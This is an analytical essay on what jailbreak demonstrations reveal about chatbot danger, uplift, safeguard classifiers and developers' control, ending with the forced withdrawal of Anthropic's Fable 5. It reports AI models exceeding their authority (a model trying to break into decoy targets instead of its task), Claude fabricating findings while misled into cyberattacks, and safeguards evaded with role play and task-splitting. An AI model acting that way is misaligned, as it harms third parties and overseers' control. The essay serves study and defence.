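Even if Carlini's account of image defences is right, it may not be good evidence about everyday reliability, because people who ask a chatbot for a recipe do not search for the worst possible wording. In the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini separated general robustness from robustness against worst-case attacks and against practical ones. In the abstract of a later lecture, *Making Adversarial ML Practical* (2024), Carlini wrote that a decade of research had had little practical impact.

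Reliability against attack and reliability in ordinary use can conflict, since defended image classifiers lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Someone who only sorts holiday photographs would be better off with the classifier that is easier to fool. Carlini argues that a failure a determined attacker cannot find is unlikely to happen by chance, so resistance to every attack would be reassuring about accidents too. But we learn little from an attacker's success about how often the same failure would happen by chance.

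Measuring everyday accuracy requires collecting ordinary questions and checking the answers. The start-up Oumi did this for The New York Times, testing Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the answers were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% of the time with Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes". The study's results depend on how closely the chosen searches resemble what people ask, but unlike a collection of screenshots, it counts correct answers as well as errors.

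An error rate of 9% is far higher than the rate Google published in 2024, when it reported finding policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. The figures are compatible because Google counted content that was harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, and a wrong date in a biography doesn't break those rules.

Large totals also need careful reading. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* reproduces the Times's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million wrong answers. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but Google deliberately leaves them out for some subjects, such as breaking news. The Decoder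 wrote only of "millions".

Ordinary and adversarial use are also harder to separate than the objection suggests. Google noted that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that some new searches seemed designed to produce errors. The person who first asked about rocks may have been trying to cause an error, but the question contained no trick, and a reliable system would have handled it. Google had red-teamed AI Overviews and tested them on samples of typical searches before launch, but it still had to fix how they handled nonsensical questions and satire once millions of people were using them.

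## What can each kind of demonstration show about misuse?

An altered image can harm the people who depend on the classifier, such as the passengers of a car that misreads a stop sign, while a jailbreak mostly endangers third parties, who may never have used a chatbot.

A car that runs a stop sign can kill someone without any further effort from the attacker, whereas someone still has to build the bomb after a chatbot answers a question about bombs. A jailbreak screenshot therefore needs more argument than a misread stop sign to count as evidence of danger.

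### From an answer to an attack

It is easy to go straight from "the chatbot answered" to "the chatbot is dangerous". The conclusion follows only if the answer is correct, the user could not easily have found it elsewhere, the user is able to act on it, and no other safeguard intervenes. Much of this comes down to uplift, which is the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available tools already give. One way to write it is as a difference between two probabilities:

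uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best other tools)

Suppose someone planning an attack would have a 3% chance of succeeding with a jailbroken chatbot and a 2% chance with a library and a search engine. The chatbot's uplift, or the increase in the chance of success, is one percentage point. A jailbreak's "attack success rate" measures only how often the chatbot complies, so it can be 100% even when the uplift is zero.

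Early screenshots of chatbots answering questions about bombs are hard to judge because the subject is alarming and the evidence is limited. Two of the best-known examples from 2023 were the napalm answer told as a grandmother's bedtime story and the bomb-making tutorial in The New York Times. Kotaku's article on the napalm answer left out the ingredients, so readers could not check it. Even a careful scoring method, such as the one Souly and colleagues proposed, rewards answers for being specific and convincing, so an incorrect recipe could still score well.

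Experts' assessments of chatbots' answers about weapons differ, either because the experts disagree or because they read different answers. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes a long answer that came close to a step-by-step protocol for producing a virus, in which experts found technical errors. But biology experts called some of ChatGPT's answers to real users "dangerously accurate", according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

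Instructions for making explosives were in print long before chatbots, so a correct answer about a simple bomb may add little. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, judged that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models, though he added that the technology was advancing. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, points out that skilled users can also turn to open models, which they can run without restrictions. If an open model would have given the same help, jailbreaking a closed one gives no uplift, but this argument fails when the closed model is much more capable than any open one.

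Users differ in whether they could act on an answer. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that, without extra precautions, its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift", or helping people with little scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the company was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know than about entirely new ones. A screenshot of a bomb recipe usually comes from someone who doesn't intend to try it, so it doesn't show whether a novice could follow the recipe.

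The remaining obstacles to misuse lie outside the conversation. A developer can monitor its service and close an account, a supplier can refuse an order, and the police can make an arrest. The people who posted the early screenshots never got far enough to face these obstacles, so their posts gave little evidence that anyone was in more danger than before, though they were good evidence that safety training had failed.

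### Four chatbots and two attack plans

US government investigators went beyond screenshots by having experts check the chatbots' answers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, studied four chatbots at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan and published the results in November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the tests only to spring 2026. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) gives April, while Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) gives May.

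The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used services. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two services to each scenario. GAO identifies the services only by letter and has withheld the prompts and the details of the plans.

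All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every plan included a method and specific locations, and the two bombing plans also gave an exact date and time. Each service's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with well-known techniques.

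GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department, and asked experts which parts it could safely validate. This is much better evidence of correctness than a screenshot, but it doesn't show that the plans would have worked, since nobody could test that by carrying out an attack.

GAO concedes in its summary that the information was not new. It argues that the chatbots added speed, because they assembled the information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That would be real uplift, because a person who can find every fact in public sources may still lack the patience or judgement to put them together, and shorter planning gives the police less time to notice.

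The companies objected, according to Raw Story, that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. The objection is a good one, because a control group would have tested the comparison between hours and weeks. Without one, GAO did not measure the uplift, though there may have been some. A better design would give the same task to two groups of similar people, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and have experts mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

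GAO also tested each service only once, so its results can't show how the services rank or how often each one fails. But all four tests succeeded, so the services were probably not hard to break for someone with the investigators' skill and half a day. If every test had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of four successes would be p⁴, which is below 5% when p is less than about 47%. A single test could involve many prompts, however, so these results don't show how often one request would work.

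The safeguards outside the model did poorly. One service locked the investigators' account only after giving them the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that GAO had used a paid US account, which it said had a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. An attacker in the United States could presumably buy the same kind of account. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, so the results describe the services as they were in the spring.

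### What does Cisco's 88% measure?

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at the networking equipment maker Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each chatbot provided such information within five turns of conversation. Constantin covered the story under a headline that also said attack success rates "hit 88%", which readers could take to mean that chatbots answered 88% of questions about biological weapons.

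The figure almost certainly comes from a different test. Cisco appears to have published no separate report on the biology questions, but *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May, gives a highest success rate of 88.30%. That rate covers many kinds of harmful request and is for one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. Grok was not among the three chatbots named in the biology test. The July result therefore shows that those three can fail, but no rate was published with it.

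The May report compares two ways of attacking 15 closed models. The researchers used 30,090 single prompts and scored the answers. They also used 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

| Share of attacks counted as successes | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
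| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

These results are useful evidence about refusals. A model that nearly always refuses a single harmful request may comply much more often in a conversation, and the customer's choice of setting can halve the attack success rate. Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern, so the success rate for single requests can't substitute for the rate in conversations, or vice versa.

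They are much weaker evidence about danger. In the single-prompt tests, success rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, most of which would not give anyone a weapon. In the longer attacks, the combined success rate for all 15 models ranged from 61.33% for requests about murder to 3.70% (two of 54 attempts) for bomb threats. Conley and Chang warn that they deliberately picked difficult prompts and that their rates do not estimate how often harm occurs in the real world. They also tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have, so an attacker may face defences that the figures don't reflect.

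Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject. Slides from Cisco (2025) show that it sells AI Defense, a product for securing businesses' AI applications, and its report recommends that organisations do more security testing before they deploy a model. This interest does not make the numbers wrong, and the report states its limits. The July test deserves more caution because outsiders cannot see which questions the researchers asked or whether the answers were correct.

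### Real attackers

The clearest documented case of real attackers misleading a model is a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, after telling it that the work was legitimate security testing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, called it the first documented case of a successful cyberattack using AI.

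This case meets most of the conditions that the bomb screenshots leave open. The attackers wanted to do harm, and some of their break-ins succeeded, though Anthropic wrote that the number was small. Claude did much of the work itself, so the attackers did not have to carry out written instructions by hand. Fredrikson had worried in 2023 about attackers hijacking systems that act without supervision, but here the attackers were the system's own users. Anthropic also wrote that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up. The group was evidently skilled before it used Claude, so the case is stronger evidence that AI can speed up and scale attacks than that it can help novices carry them out. Anthropic eventually noticed and closed the accounts, which limited the damage but did not prevent it.

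Criminals have used similar deceptions. In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) reported in August that Talos, Cisco's security research group, had read attackers' prompts and found that the attackers had misled models into helping them.

Much real misuse may need no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts, banned by the company, that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some prompts by hand and also ran an automated chatbot. A friendly message to a stranger breaks no rule by itself, so a model can help with a scam like this even if its safety training hasn't failed.

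Chatbots have also helped users who did little to hide that they were planning violence. Late in 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning attacks such as school shootings and bombings. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A demonstration like this shows more about ordinary safety training than a jailbreak does, because a real teenager could do the same without knowing a jailbreak prompt such as DAN.

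People who later carried out attacks have used chatbots too. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, who used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. It also lists a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a plan and a manifesto with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. These cases leave no doubt about intent, but they don't establish uplift, since a man who asks ChatGPT about explosives might otherwise have searched on Google, and a stabbing needs little technical help.

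Developers' reports also record attempts that failed or that the company stopped. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, according to ABC News. The same report covers five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) adds that the company blocked attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance. A developer's report can include only the misuse that the developer noticed, so it shows cases where the company's monitoring worked, and outsiders cannot tell how many attempts went undetected.

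### Do jailbreak demonstrations exaggerate the danger?

In GNET's summary, developers consistently respond to the alarming tests by saying that many used older models, that newer models would refuse the most serious requests, and that the examples do not "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person could do. Developers benefit from that conclusion, but independent experts also cautioned that a chatbot alone does not make a complex biological weapon easy to produce.

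Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the opposite view. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), he turned to ChatGPT in 2023 for help with building a germ deadly enough to kill large numbers of people. Its instructions were accurate and included a shopping list of raw materials. Esvelt put the unassembled components into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks.

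Esvelt's demonstration went further than any screenshot, because he checked the instructions and obtained the parts. But he is an expert who could tell good advice from bad, and a novice might have gone wrong where he did not. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* relays other specialists' view that chatbots could be especially dangerous in the hands of trained scientists. If they are right, testing only whether a beginner could follow the instructions would miss the greater danger.

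Part of the dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sceptics say that a novice with perfect written instructions would still fail in the laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* with the case of a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry he needed to build a bomb. They argue that language models can put into words much of what such a project requires.

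The Norwegian case supports half of their argument, because it suggests that a determined amateur can act on written information, at least in chemistry. But the bomber built his device in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, so the case also shows that someone could do this without a chatbot. Growing or assembling a virus may also require skills that making explosives does not.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to dismiss than a staged test, because the users are not researchers trying to make a point. Since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high school biology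 student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. These users are a tiny share of everyone who uses ChatGPT, and many of them may only have been curious.

Much of the disagreement comes from weighing probability against scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack with a chatbot's help. If it raises each one's chance of setting off a bomb that kills ten people by 10 percentage points, the expected number of extra deaths is

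100 × 0.10 × 10 = 100

If it raises each one's chance of releasing a disease that kills a million people by only 0.01 percentage points, the number is

100 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Someone can therefore accept that chatbots give novices almost no help with biology and still consider that help the greater danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons this way. He wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", because of how destructive an attack could be and how hard it would be to defend against. The argument's weakness is that its conclusion depends on a very small probability that no published jailbreak test has measured. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the two dangers would be equal.

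Safeguards strict enough for that risk also hinder legitimate research. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Esvelt would accept some interference with research. According to Ynetnews, he wants companies to withhold more kinds of biological information from everyone except people they have vetted. The disease researchers could still get answers if they passed the vetting.

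The charge of exaggeration is strongest against the 2023 screenshots, which showed a chatbot repeating information of unknown accuracy to someone who did not intend to use it. It is weakest for hacking, where a model can both describe an attack and carry it out, and where real attackers have already succeeded. Biology is in between, because experts have confirmed that some of the answers are accurate, but it is still disputed how much they would help someone in a laboratory.

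## What can each kind of demonstration show about developers' control of their models?

GoogLeNet's developers wanted it to label images correctly, but there was no label they wanted it to withhold. Labelling a panda "gibbon" was therefore only a mistake, and hardly anyone used the picture to argue that the developers had lost control of the network. A user who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot, however, has bypassed a restriction the developer chose to put on the model.

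Some image classifiers, such as content filters, enforce rules. Carlini and colleagues mention these filters as systems that real adversaries want to evade, and an altered picture that gets past one has circumvented its owner's rule. But the panda, turtle and guacamole cat demonstrations all used ordinary classifiers, which weren't enforcing rules.

### Why does safety training fail?

In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt offered an early, two-part explanation of why jailbreaks work. The first part is "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by ignoring an instruction or writing something improbable. Sometimes the model complies instead. DAN worked partly in this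 way, by giving ChatGPT detailed instructions for playing a character.

The second part is "mismatched generalization". A model learns from a much wider variety of text than its safety training covers. It can therefore interpret some unusual kinds of request that never came up in safety training, and it answers them as it would any other request.

Wei and colleagues tested jailbreaks built on these ideas against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' red-teaming, which the developers had already used to improve their models. For every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model. Of 317 new requests, at least one of the three strongest jailbreaks worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

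Claude's results also suggest why fixing one kind of jailbreak is not enough. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak failed, but other kinds still worked. Claude even refused a harmless request written in a role-play style.

Wei and colleagues thought that a more capable model would not be safer. GPT-3.5 withstood some disguised requests only because it could not understand them, while GPT-4 understood them and sometimes answered. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter cannot flag a request that only the model can understand.

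Later evidence mostly supports this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared models' capability, measured by a difficult science test, with their resistance to attack in a public competition. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer put into them.

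The explanation is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are still not well understood.

### From jailbreaks to alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values or their developers' intentions. Some researchers see jailbreaks as evidence that nobody can yet do this reliably. No single paper sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit together like this:

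1. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests with much the same methods they use to instil other behaviour.
2. Jailbreaks show that this training works on most inputs and fails on some.
3. If a determined adversary cannot make a model do something, the model will not do it by chance. A model that can be broken offers no such assurance.
4. A single failure of a sufficiently powerful AI could be a disaster.
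5. Current training therefore cannot give the assurance that a powerful AI would require.

The second premise has the most evidence. The first is harder to judge because researchers often use "alignment" in a narrower sense. Zou and colleagues, for example, used it to mean only that a model does not produce harmful content. They added that their results would "likely apply to other alignment objectives", which might include honesty, but they did not test any.

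The third premise repeats Carlini's argument about accidents. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he addressed that argument to people who worry less about attackers than about a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user. The inference still holds in only one direction.

It also assumes an adversary who searches much better than chance. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every million ordinary conversations. A billion conversations would produce about a thousand failures, but testers who made 198,000 random attempts would have only an 18% chance of seeing any. Real testers look where failures are more likely, so finding none is stronger evidence than it would be from random attempts, though it is hard to say how much stronger.

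The fourth premise, as Carlini and colleagues state it, is that if advanced language models could threaten humanity's existence, as some alignment researchers believe, an attack that made such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating".

### Is a jailbroken model out of control or too obedient?

A jailbroken chatbot is doing what somebody asked. The developer has lost control of it to the user, but nothing in the exchange suggests that the chatbot has aims of its own. Many people who worry about alignment fear a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Competing objectives strengthen the objection that jailbreaks don't demonstrate this kind of failure, because a model that breaks a rule to follow an instruction is being too obedient to the user.

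Carlini's premise doesn't close the gap, because a model with an aim of its own would not misbehave at random and might behave well whenever it recognised a test. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The institute had jailbroken every system it tested, yet it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself or hide its abilities unprompted. At least in those tests, models that were easy to jailbreak showed no visible aims of their own.

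Developers have since faced models that exceed their authority even when the user is not malicious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers and reports a separate test for each.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in jailbreak tests on hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into decoy targets instead of doing its assigned task | 56% | 0% |

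OpenAI based the decoy test on an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking evaluation compromised Hugging Face's systems. It ran the test without the finished product's safeguards, so the 56% does not describe normal use. Still, a perfect score on the jailbreak test would not have ruled out this behaviour. Both results improved between the two models. Resisting jailbreaks and staying within limits might therefore have a common cause, but OpenAI changed several parts of its training, and two models are too few to tell.

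The objection weakens the argument from jailbreaks but doesn't refute it. A jailbreak is good evidence that a developer tried to instil a behaviour and left gaps, and other behaviour instilled by similar training may have gaps too. But jailbreaks can't show what a model would do in those gaps if nobody were giving it instructions.

### Seventeen hundred hours

Developers have become better at preventing jailbreaks, and much of the progress has come from safeguard classifiers. Anthropic reports that its first generation, called Constitutional Classifiers, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%, and one participant in a public contest with prizes found a universal jailbreak.

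Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper version that works in two stages. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of internal numbers. A small program called a linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the products to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has already calculated the numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing and can check every exchange. In a trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, a separate language model that considers the question and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

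final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Checking the question and answer together matters because an answer in coded language can look innocent on its own.

Anthropic invited people to attack this system and several earlier ones. The attackers had to find one method that got answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the scoring criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Against the final system, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts.

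| System | Attempts | Methods that answered at least six questions | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

CNAS reported "zero universal jailbreaks" for the final system, which is correct if "universal" means all eight questions. But elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. The one method that got answers to at least six of the eight questions seems to meet that definition.

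The final system also faced the fewest attempts. At the previous generation's rate of success, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If such discoveries occur independently and at random, the chance of finding no more than one would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The new system is probably stronger, but luck could explain some of the difference. The same calculation gives 48% when the new system is compared with the two-stage system without the probe, so the count alone is hardly any evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. The probe's clearer benefit was making the safeguards about eight times cheaper to run.

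A contest is also limited by who enters it. No participant found a method that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Six hours

UK AISI's testers needed no more than six hours to break OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak in April 2026, according to CNAS. This does not show that the progress of January had been reversed, because the two tests involved different companies' safeguards and different attackers. The British test also concerned hacking, where harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones. UK AISI's team breaks models professionally, and in February it had developed a new automated method that CNAS credits with making jailbreaks easier to find.

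The institute may also have had help that a criminal would lack. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave its testers unreleased prototypes, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some protections so they could examine others separately. If the institute had similar access this time, six hours would underestimate how long an outsider would need.

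In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK AISI team, calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric". The same testers took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore report truthfully that its model is very hard to break while users post screenshots of it being rude.

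### Several layers, and the harmless requests they block

Developers no longer expect one safeguard to stop everything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls its combination of safeguards "defense in depth". The appeal is easy to see with invented numbers. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, all three will miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attack in a thousand. But if the same disguise fools all three, they will still miss one in ten. Layers are useful to the extent that they fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's judgements differed more from a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' judgements differed from each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

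Google got less encouraging results from a similar system, built to detect requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system used a full language model only when its probe was unsure, about 8% of the time, and made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone. But it did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted to it.

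Every layer also blocks some harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic for a month without letting it affect users. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with a published rate of 0.38% for the first generation. The new design explains only part of this drop, because the version of the old design that they used for comparison flagged just 0.073%.

Even at a rate of 0.05%, most blocked requests can be harmless. Suppose that 50 of those million requests are real attacks and the system catches them all. The other 450 blocked requests, or 90%, are harmless. These will also come disproportionately from certain professions. Few people ask a chatbot about dangerous chemistry, so the average rate can be low even if the rate for chemists is high. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did.

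Harmful hacking requests are especially difficult to tell from legitimate ones. A security engineer looking for a flaw to repair may ask the same question as a criminal looking for one to exploit, and Kramár and colleagues note that both resemble ordinary programming requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then unlocks these low-risk requests, while the dangerous ones remain blocked. Anthropic made the margin unusually wide for Fable 5, which at launch also blocked almost all questions about biology. A wide margin makes jailbreaks less serious but makes the model less useful to its intended users.

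By adjusting a classifier's threshold, a developer can reduce missed attacks only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A better classifier or better training can reduce both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

### Broken at what cost?

Researchers who attacked image classifiers seldom needed to ask how much effort an attack took. With the model's weights, making an altered picture takes a fraction of a second, and the defences mostly failed anyway. For chatbots, the effort needed to break a system is now more informative than whether it can be broken. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a successful attack alone doesn't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one.

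The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. Both could be broken, but the first took an expert ten minutes with a method that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

Hours are still an incomplete measure of how hard a system is to break. In Anthropic's contest, the one serious jailbreak of the final system took 30 hours to find, but all the participants together spent 1,736. A new attacker who expects to need 30 hours is ignoring the time everyone else spent. But if the first successful attacker publishes the method, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the gap.

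Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks that disguise requests, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Developers can't depend on this loss of quality for protection, because the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

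Defending a model also takes resources. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one standard AI chip for about 80 years. Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, and told his audience that developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks and aims to make successful ones expensive. UK AISI similarly argues that imperfect safeguards are useful because they can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing the software that attackers would target. This approach works only for models that stay on the developer's computers, since anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply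 remove its safety training.

If jailbreaking a model takes a lot of time and money, many criminals will fail, because they have limited amounts of both and may lose their accounts before they succeed. This difficulty is less reassuring if one failure of a powerful AI could be a disaster, because a well-funded attacker would have to succeed only once.

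## How have governments acted on jailbreak demonstrations?

At first, governments encouraged people to break chatbots. In August 2023, two weeks after the suffix paper came out, the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas held a public red-teaming event with the White House's support. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supplied language models, and about 2,200 people attacked them in 50-minute sessions. One task was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. The organisers kept the details private for several months, and no company had to withdraw a model.

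UK AISI has tested leading models for the British government since November 2023. In 2024 it reported that all five language models it had examined were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It did not name the models, and Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that such secrecy makes results hard for the public to interpret.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is responsible for this kind of testing in the United States. By June 2026, Anthropic had been working with US officials on pre-release tests for nearly two years. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also attacked four chatbots that spring. But until that June, the US government had never restricted an AI model because of a jailbreak.

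### Less than four days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for public release (Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Mythos could find several flaws and combine them into an attack on its own. It was also the first model to complete both of UK AISI's practice ranges for testing hacking (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore rested on its safeguards. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected (Axios, 2026, *How Amazon and the White House ended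 Anthropic's Fable*).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. Nolan reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but Kahn found it unclear exactly when Amazon did so or why it had decided to run the tests.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

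Nolan got this from two sources familiar with Amazon. In its public statement, Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice on security risks, which gives a different impression. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but it does not name the companies or describe what they reported. Officials may therefore have known about more than Amazon's finding.

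Accounts of the next day come from both sides:

| Friday 12 June, Eastern time | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
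| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrived | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Export controls normally limit what a company may send abroad. US rules also treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone.

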